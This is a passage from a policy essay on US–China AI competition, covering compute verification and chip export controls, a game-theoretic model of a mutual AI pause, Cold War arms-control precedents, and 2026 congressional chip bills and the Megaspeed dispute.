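The location check doesn't work on chips in a warehouse, and it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Those chips could have passed every location check.

Visits can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If smugglers have taken 5 per cent of the chips, a request for 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one.

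The audit is the least developed step. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computing. Electricity meters may help, because large training runs produce synchronised surges in power, though a developer could try to disguise the surges. Auditors could also rerun a random sample of declared jobs and check that the results match. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people work on such methods.

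In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) would avoid the technical problem by having the United States and China put inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read code, messages and computer logs, and question employees. This would expose trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja think the two governments can steal most of them anyway. Even if that is true, tolerating some theft is easier than inviting a rival's officials in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main challenges for any AI agreement.

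A country can also declare some sites honestly while keeping others secret. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in Iraq focused on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

### Slowing China, bargaining with it and checking a limit

People often use the term "chip controls" for policies with quite different aims.

| Aim | What Washington does | What it needs from Beijing |
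|---|---|---|
| Slowing China | Withholds chips and chipmaking machines for as long as it can | Nothing |
| Bargaining | Withholds them until Beijing makes a concession | A concession worth the chips |
| Checking a mutual limit | Helps to count chips in both countries, and opens its own data centres | Consent, honest records and access |

IFP wants all three. It estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have only about 10 times as much to use as Chinese developers, because China also buys, rents and smuggles American chips. IFP argues that tighter controls would extend the American lead, which it puts at eight months, and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Meanwhile, it wants the United States to develop verification technology and discuss it with China in the new AI dialogue.

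These aims can conflict. Washington can use a control as a bargaining counter only if it is willing to lift it, and once lifted, the control no longer slows China.

Export controls meant to slow China can also make verification harder. A Chinese company that has smuggled chips has good reason not to declare them, since doing so would amount to a confession. The controls therefore create some of the hidden stock that inspectors would later have to find. An amnesty for declared chips might help, but only if Beijing believed that Washington wouldn't use the declarations to tighten the controls. A list of Chinese data centres would also help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that MAIM envisages.

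Avellar and Grunewald see a benefit in the overlap, because enforcing export controls would test tools that a later agreement could use. This is plausible technically but less so politically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a government can enforce its own export controls with a mechanism that other countries don't trust. A mutual limit needs a mechanism that both sides trust, and Beijing may not accept one that Washington built to catch Chinese buyers.

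### Chips sold with verification built in

Washington could sell China chips that report their location or block certain kinds of work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests slowing the connections between chips, so that a buyer can't combine them into the large clusters that frontier training needs. Governments could then sell these chips to countries they would not trust with normal ones. A chip could also require approval from several parties before it runs.

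In principle this could suit both restrainers, who would get trade and remove a Chinese grievance, and safety advocates, who would get chips they could locate and perhaps limit. It also fits Triolo's proposal to sell China chips for inference, since slower connections would make these chips less useful for training. But AI agents run on inference, so the limit would not prevent many dangerous uses.

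Beijing would have to trust the hardware, because a lock that stops forbidden training could also let Washington switch off Chinese data centres in a crisis. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique can prove that a factory hasn't tampered with a chip, and recommends neutral verification bodies. IFP concedes that American government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology, but thinks speed probably matters more than international acceptance. Putting speed first makes sense for export enforcement, but it could be a serious mistake if the aim is an agreement with China.

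The arrangement would also have to be symmetrical, because Beijing would see the locks as another export control if only the chips sold to China carried them. The locks would be much closer to arms control if American data centres carried the same ones and neither government could change them alone. The technology may take several years to develop, so it can't settle the current dispute over H200s.

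### What a large Chinese chip industry would change

Chips are easier to count while China makes few of them. If McGuire's low estimate of Huawei's output is right, foreign production and sales records still cover most of the world's supply. Outsiders would depend on Beijing's records and on access to Chinese factories to count China's chips if China made most of its own.

A small error would then matter more. If China hid 5 per cent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, 56,000 would be missing from the count, compared with 500,000 if it had 10 million of its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that for an industry it had built to escape foreign control.

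Critics of the controls can use this against safety advocates. If Triolo is right that denying chips to China speeds up the growth of its own chip industry, the controls are gradually destroying the concentrated supply chain that makes verification possible. An Nvidia chip sold openly has a serial number and a sales record outside China, while a Huawei chip may have neither.

Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, keep production concentrated. Someone who cared only about counting chips might therefore sell China finished chips but keep withholding the machines. Restrainers would get part of what they want, but Beijing wants to make its own chips and probably would not welcome this bargain.

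### Gan's model of a pause

Suppose both countries agree to stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. Each needs to know how long it would have to respond if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this response time for a pause of the kind *AI 2040* proposes.

In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, by learning from the leader. When the leader stands still, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If its own research runs at a constant speed,

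catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9, so about 80 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if the cheating starts a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years, although the gap in AI capability hasn't changed.

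Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. If the other country catches it in time and restarts its own programme, the cheat gets 1. With a probability *c* of being caught in time, cheating is worth

*c* + 3.2(1 − *c*).

This equals 2.5 when *c* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But as the catch-up time shrinks, they have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching one, which costs more. On Gan's figures, the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

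| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries could support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country takes two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Each row makes a separate change to the main example, so the gains cannot be added together. Matched safety research makes the pause less likely to end in catastrophe, so keeping to it is worth more. The pause is far from secure even while both countries support it. If inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, a country that cheats anyway will succeed about two times in three.

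Gan's results give little support to slowing China by denying it chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, Gan's rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Halving the diffusion of American methods by protecting them better adds 2.9 months. The results do not show which policy is the best value, because the cuts differ in size and Gan does not estimate their costs.

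A mutual limit on new chips looks more useful, since the catch-up time falls during the pause only because compute keeps growing. *AI 2040* lets compute grow, but one participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040* would restrict the supply instead, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The case for restricting algorithms more tightly than chips is that a secret project can adopt a published method much more easily than it can acquire a data centre.

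### The inputs Gan assumed

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, and assumed values for the growth of compute, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The model also assumes that every report of cheating is true and public, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, support for the pause could end at month 12.4. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, support ends at month 10.9.

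The follower in the main example may also be too weak to represent China. It does its own research as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, while IFP puts China's at about 10 per cent. Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with 10 per cent would work at about 32 per cent of the leader's speed, compared with 13 per cent in the main example. In Gan's results, the pause ends at month 8 when the follower works at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and at month 2.5 when it works at 42 per cent. If the rest of the model is right, an agreement with China might fail much sooner than month 18.9.

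Fear of AI can also weaken the agreement. In the main example, a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, but the underlying scenario implies an 80 per cent chance. At 80 per cent, a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the pause would again be impossible to sustain.

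### What this means for parity, and how a restrainer could answer

Rough parity in compute makes a pause harder to police. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and on Gan's figures the agreement can't start. It could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the two countries would then need only 3.45 months to respond.

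If the countries are equal in capability too, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is harmless. On Gan's figures, cheating would have to produce a lead of at least 6.89 months of progress before it did decisive damage.

So selling China enough chips to close the gap in compute, with no inspections in return, would make a later pause harder. A restrainer who accepts parity because no lead will be decisive can point out that Gan assumes being ahead for a while is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause still loses the final race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If a temporary lead is worth little, cheating may have a lower payoff than the 2.5 that each country gets from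 the pause. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and neither country needs to be deterred from cheating.

A restrainer can also argue that counting chips doesn't require denying them to China. Inspectors need records, access and Beijing's consent, and a long campaign to hold China back puts all three at risk. Choussat and Khoja's proposal helps this argument, because inspectors inside the companies would do most of the checking, and chip records would mainly help rule out hidden projects. However, the proposal keeps export controls and sabotage in reserve in case either country refuses inspection or later withdraws.

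This answer justifies selling chips to data centres that inspectors can visit much better than it justifies lifting the controls. AI safety probably does require that chips can be counted, but it requires denying them to China only if Beijing refuses to have them counted. Washington has not tested whether Beijing would refuse. It could do so by offering to license chips for declared Chinese data centres, under the same inspections it would accept at American ones.

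## What Cold War détente shows

Most of the milder proposals for the AI rivalry have precedents in détente, the easing of the US–Soviet rivalry through agreements and trade, mainly from 1969 to 1979. Inspecting a rival's data centres would be new, however. RAND's withdrawn report uses détente as its main evidence that rivals can calm a contest without ending it. Gallagher and Pottinger think détente was a mistake that Washington risks repeating with China.

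### A hotline and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Each government ran the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Washington wanted to keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

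The hotline needed no inspectors because each side would notice if the other failed to answer. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the ship were on a rescue mission. The two governments modernised the link three times, and it remained in service after the Soviet Union dissolved.

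A US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is a closer model for the AI incident channel than the hotline. It required each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Washington and Moscow had therefore agreed on which incidents to report, as Washington and Beijing have not done for AI. The US and Soviet governments signed it on the same day as the agreement on the first hotline upgrade, which a working group from the arms control delegations had negotiated, according to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984).

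The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed harassment and collisions between American and Soviet warships. Captains had to keep clear of the other navy's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. Each captain could see what the other was doing, naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement outlasted détente, and serious incidents became rarer, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

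The annual naval meetings resemble the modest dialogue among specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander want for AI. The naval rules would suit AI-controlled drones, and the United States and China already have some rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The naval rules would work much less well for AI agents in computer networks, because the victim of an intrusion often can't tell whose agent was responsible.

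### Limits on missiles

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site, so that neither could hope to shoot down a retaliatory strike. Each country monitored the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, and took its suspicions to a joint commission.

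American intelligence counted Soviet missile launchers accurately. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that Moscow had 1,527 intercontinental missile launchers in October 1972. Soviet records published in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) show 1,293 for that year, excluding older missiles. Adding about 210 older launchers gives roughly 1,500, so the American estimate was off by about 2 per cent.

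Both countries kept to the freeze after it expired in 1977. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, and although the Senate never ratified it, Reagan observed its limits for several years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

SALT I did not limit MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970 and did not want to give up its lead. The Soviet Union followed in 1974. By 1979, according to Podvig, its land-based missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads, whereas the American ones had carried about 2,200 in the mid-1970s. American officials began to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. The American lead in MIRVs lasted about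 four years, which should warn supporters of AI primacy who would accept only limits that leave American strengths untouched.

Whether the fear was justified depended on accuracy, which is much harder to observe than the number of silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance within which half the warheads land, called the circular error probable (*CEP*). If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *R*, its chance of doing so is

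1 − 0.5^((*R*/*CEP*)²).

Suppose that *R* is 300 metres and that the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. The table uses Podvig's figures for accuracy.

| Soviet missiles | *CEP*, American estimate | Chance of destroying the silo | *CEP*, Soviet data | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, from 1974 | 470 m | 43% | 700 m | 22% |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | about 250 m | 86% | about 400 m | 54% |

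Using the actual mix of Soviet missiles and warheads, Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy missile silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. That overestimate helped justify a large American arms build-up.

A cap on chips would be the closest AI counterpart to SALT I. Inspectors could count chips much as satellites counted launchers, but the ability of the models running on those chips would be harder to measure, as missile accuracy was. A government could therefore know its rival's compute fairly well and still badly overestimate the rival's AI.

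The ABM Treaty resembles RAND's proposed promise not to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. It could be a model for limits on AI that tracks submarines or guides missile defences, but it would be a poor one for cyber security, because no government would agree to leave flaws in its own power grid so that a rival could still attack it.

### Two agreements without checks

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow in May 1972. They promised to avoid military confrontations and agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" at the other's expense were inconsistent with this aim. The text also recognised the two countries' security interests on the basis of equality, which Moscow prized. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether either country had broken the principles.

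The Basic Principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 failed their first serious test 17 months later. Moscow learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel and did not warn Washington. When Brezhnev later threatened to send troops to the region, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Neither government formally renounced the principles, but they had little effect after that.

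"Constructive strategic stability" looks more like the Basic Principles than any other agreement in the AI rivalry does. Beijing wants recognition and respect for its core interests, as Moscow did, while Washington wants better conduct from Beijing. The precedent suggests that signing a phrase both sides like but understand differently can make matters worse, because each may later accuse the other of breaking a promise the other never thought it had made.

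The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a much more precise agreement that also had no inspections. It banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, but secretly broke it on a very large scale. From the 1970s it expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

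The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and a worrying one for any unverifiable pledge on military AI. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, so American officials could assume that Moscow had little reason to cheat. The same reasoning makes the Lima statement on nuclear weapons look safe, and it is probably sounder there. But Washington misjudged what Moscow wanted in 1972 and could misjudge what Beijing wants.

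### The ball-bearing grinders

In 1972 Washington licensed the sale to the Soviet Union of American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, says that Moscow eventually imported 164 of the machines and that such bearings are essential to missile guidance. *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treats the claim that the machines made Soviet MIRVs possible as an allegation.

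Later evidence counts against the stronger versions of this charge. According to Podvig, Soviet engineers began work on their first MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, before Washington granted the licence, and those missiles proved less accurate than the Americans had thought. The versions they began developing in 1976 were considerably more accurate, largely because of better guidance. The grinders may have contributed to this improvement, but the sale did not give Moscow the first-strike capability that critics feared.

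The Hoover Institution attributes the Soviet Union's poor accuracy to its difficulty in making tiny circuits. If so, critics of the sale worried about the wrong component, and denying Moscow advanced chips mattered more than denying it bearings. This strengthens the case for chip controls today. It strengthens the case for controlling chipmaking machines even more, because a lithography machine, like a grinder, keeps producing components for years, whereas an H200 chip is more like a batch of finished bearings.

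OTA also describes an early attempt to monitor computing. An American company had supplied a large computer to the Kama River truck factory, and the contract required the company to report to the Commerce Department on how the Soviets used the computer's time. The reports arrived as enormous printouts, which officials spot-checked at most. The lists of remote users that the H200 rule requires could easily get as little scrutiny.

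Refusing licences would also have closed only one of Moscow's routes to Western technology. Soviet intelligence services obtained about 70 per cent of the most significant military-related items that Moscow acquired from the West, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*.

The Soviet economy's trouble absorbing foreign technology gave Washington some protection that it doesn't have against China. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that Soviet military industries learned well from foreign technology, but that the weaker civilian industries, which received most of the imports, learned badly. He thought obstacles inside the Soviet system did more to stop Western technology from spreading than any embargo could. Chinese AI companies are civilian and learn very quickly, so a technology sale that would have been fairly harmless in 1975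 might matter much more now.

OTA suggested that imports may have held back Soviet innovation by replacing it. This supports Lutnick's hope that American chips will make China dependent.

### Why détente broke down

American and Soviet leaders meant different things by détente. Many Americans expected Moscow to stop seeking gains abroad. Soviet leaders expected to keep competing for influence everywhere, but under rules to prevent a clash between the two powers, as the historian Adam Ulam explains in a passage quoted by RAND.

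The difference mattered most in the Third World. In 1975 Moscow armed one side in Angola's civil war and supported the Cuban troops who fought for it, while Washington secretly backed its opponents. Soviet weapons and more Cuban troops then helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia in 1978. Washington worked to push Moscow out of Middle Eastern diplomacy. Détente lasted longer in Europe, where both powers had come to accept the dividing line. This contrast gives some support to separate spheres for AI, and suggests that an agreement that ignores third countries could break down over them.

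Trade failed for a different reason, a dispute over emigration. In 1972 Nixon promised the Soviet Union ordinary tariffs, and Moscow agreed to pay part of its wartime debts. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, concerned mainly about Soviet Jews, then added an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that denied ordinary tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, then rose to 51,000 in 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment could not establish whether the amendment had affected it.

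The loss of credits probably mattered more than the tariffs. OTA found that all Soviet orders for complete American-built factories came during the short period when Moscow could get American government credits. Afterwards it could borrow elsewhere. In 1977 West Germany and France provided about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the United States provided $945 million. Washington has more leverage with AI chips than it had with credits, because no other country sells chips as good as Nvidia's. But Beijing, like Moscow then, has reason to worry that Congress will add conditions to a president's bargain.

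The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente. On 4 January 1980, Carter suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc and asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II. By the time of the invasion, Moscow had less to lose from angering Washington, since it had no trade agreement and SALT II was already in trouble. Ulam blamed American mistakes as much as Soviet aggression for the end of détente.

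### Whether détente rescued Moscow

Critics argue that détente gave a failing Soviet system credit, technology and respectability, and that the system collapsed only when Reagan restored the pressure. The Heritage Foundation says American superiority in military technology did perhaps more than anything else to win the Cold War. Moscow certainly used the 1970s to expand its missile forces and germ-weapons programme.

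RAND replies that détente did the Soviet Union little good. It cites the historian Sergei Radchenko, who found that the planning system often wasted Western technology. Another historian, Vladislav Zubok, argues that hopes of Western investment weakened support for the reforms the economy needed, while foreign travel and entertainment undermined official claims about Soviet life. He calls the partial opening "a poison rather than a medicine". Brezhnev also made real concessions, including giving up the goal of nuclear superiority.

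Reagan's record doesn't fully fit the critics' account either. He lifted Carter's grain embargo and, after learning in 1983 that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, wrote to reassure them. Zubok thinks the earlier pressure had strengthened hardliners in Moscow. Reagan's biographer Max Boot, whom RAND also cites, credits the Soviet collapse mostly to Gorbachev. He attributes the weak economy Gorbachev inherited mainly to falling oil prices and central planning.

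RAND makes a good case that détente did not save the Soviet Union. American trade was too small. Gustafson puts American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union at $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold it. High oil prices probably did far more to sustain the Soviet economy in the 1970s.

RAND's stronger claim, that détente very likely hastened the Soviet crisis, is harder to establish because oil, Gorbachev and the war in Afghanistan also contributed. The argument is also awkward to make to Chinese leaders, who have studied the Soviet collapse closely. If Americans recommend détente because it helped bring down the Soviet Union, they give Beijing a reason to refuse it.

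### Where AI is different

SALT I depended on large, fixed objects that took a long time to build. Data centres share some of these features, so the lesson that each side can accept a limit it can check for itself applies fairly well to large sites, but not to a model's weights. A secret AI project would look more like Biopreparat than a missile field, because the same laboratory and staff could do permitted or forbidden work.

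Nuclear parity was also easier to measure than AI parity would be, but Americans still argued about it. In the late 1970s the United States had more strategic warheads overall, while the Soviet Union had more on land-based missiles, and those missiles could carry more weight. Critics of arms control used measures that put Moscow ahead, according to Podvig. With rough parity in AI, there would be many more measures, including compute, benchmark scores and factory robots, so a politician who wanted to claim that America was falling behind could always find one to support the claim.

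The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles and commanded the ships, so their agreements bound the people who had to carry them out. Private companies build most advanced AI, so even an agreement as simple as the one that set up the Moscow-Washington hotline would need domestic laws to back it up.

Limits on missiles also saved money, while limits on AI would reduce companies' sales and might slow economic growth in both countries. Pressure to abandon an AI agreement would therefore come from businesses as well as the military.

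The pace of AI progress makes the SALT model even less suitable. The SALT I talks took 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed AI models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that rate held, it would grow about 44-fold in 30 months. An AI agreement would need limits that officials could revise every few months, so it would be more like the annual naval meetings than a treaty.

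The most important difference may be how much a mistake would matter. Washington overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and missed most of the germ-weapons programme, but neither mistake was fatal, because each country had thousands of warheads and could destroy the other whatever its rival was hiding. The United States and China could probably survive some cheating on AI for the same reason, unless AI made it possible to disable a nuclear deterrent, a danger that détente offers no example of rivals managing.

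## Whether Washington's politics would allow it

Nixon's trade bargain with Moscow broke down after Congress added the Jackson–Vanik conditions to a promise he had already made. A president who wanted to accommodate China on AI would run the same risk. His own officials, American companies and his successor could also undo the bargain, though some concessions would be easier to undo than others.

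| Concession | Who can make it | Who can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement, regular talks or a hotline | The president | The next president |
| Licences for chips | The Commerce Department, under the president | Congress, by passing a law, or a later administration |
| Leaving Chinese companies off a blacklist | The Commerce Department, by doing nothing | Other departments and congressional investigators, by exposing the inaction |
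| Making American companies report AI accidents | Congress and the president together | Either of them, often after lobbying by the companies |
| A treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | 34 senators |

American law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that commits the United States to limiting its armed forces in a militarily significant way. A binding version of the promise Bessent described after Shenzhen might therefore need Congress's approval, while an informal one would not.

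### The chip bills

Trump's decision to sell China the H200 upended what Lawfare describes as a long-standing bipartisan consensus on restricting chip exports. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded in December 2025 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act, both proposed before the decision, would also write limits on chip exports into law.

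| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill (77–20), but missing from the final version |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China for 18 months and let Congress review licences for others | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 21 January 2026: 42–2, with one member voting present |
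| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 26 March 2026: 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026 |

The 2025 Senate vote total reported in Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) was for the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of support for the GAIN AI Act. The two committee votes are better evidence. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports the first, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports the second.

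The last three bills are now close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them to this year's defence bill. His approval was the last they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Trump could veto this one, but Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

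The AI OVERWATCH Act would mostly prohibit chip sales that Trump isn't allowing now. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, says it affirms the president's own ban on selling the most advanced chips (*WBIW's Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA (2026)*). But it would prevent Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips until about the middle of 2028, roughly half a year before he leaves office.

The review of other licences would constrain the president less. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reports that two committees would have 30 days to examine a licence and try to block it. If blocking a licence takes a joint resolution, as blocking an arms sale does, the president could veto that too. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution.

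The MATCH Act could do the most to limit a bargain with China, because Beijing probably values chipmaking machines more than chips. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with America's. Negotiators have already softened it, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

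The Chip Security Act could help a later agreement, because inspectors would also need to know where chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, criticizes the House committee's version for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and for letting it settle for periodic inspections, which give smugglers time to move the chips.

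### Bessent, Lutnick and Megaspeed

Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department has accommodated China partly by not adding companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to buy certain American technology. Commerce leads the interagency committee that decides which companies to add. By November 2026, the department had added none for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. This kind of concession requires no vote or announcement, but it is hard to defend when a company left off the list causes a scandal.

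That company was Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

- **2024:** Commerce investigators began examining Megaspeed.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, citing permission from Lutnick's deputy Jeffrey Kessler. The case later moved to the Justice Department. This account comes from unnamed officials, as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges.
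- **Autumn 2025:** White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed.
- **May 2026:** Lutnick received a memo on the problem, overseen by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, shortly before the Beijing summit.
- **5 November 2026:** Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list, according to Curi and Caputo's sources. Commerce denies that the conversation took place.
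- **12 November:** Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after his ties to a former Megaspeed executive raised security concerns (AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026)).
- **16 November:** Commerce issued the rule on overseas data centres.

Bessent made the dispute public the day after Huang resigned. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Rogelberg also cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted cancelling a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to Tencent.

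The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. Bessent, Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already been pushing for new restrictions while Commerce resisted, according to a CNN report summarised in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Four days is also very little time to write such a rule. But officials had been urging action for a year without success, and it is hard to believe they would have won that week without the scandal.

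Trump, quoted by ChinaTechNews, said that in the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick, one wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other wanted a "blow-up". That isn't quite right, since Bessent negotiated the AI incident channel and the trade truce. He seems to want both agreed guardrails and tight chip controls, much as Anthropic does. Lutnick is closer to accommodation on chips, but for commercial reasons and to avoid another trade war, and neither man is a restrainer.

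The dispute also shows Beijing that an American promise can depend on which department is in favour at the time. Trump said he had no plans to dismiss Lutnick and that he understood both sides. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 23 November, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026), and the new rule stayed in place.

Congress is now using hearings to limit Lutnick's discretion. He agreed to testify to Scott's committee on 10 December and then withdrew. Scott threatened to compel him to testify and told Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server company Super Micro to preserve documents, as ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has since confirmed that he will appear on 17 December. Even if the hearing produces no new law, officials will be slower to sign licences they expect to have to explain on television.

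### Companies on both sides

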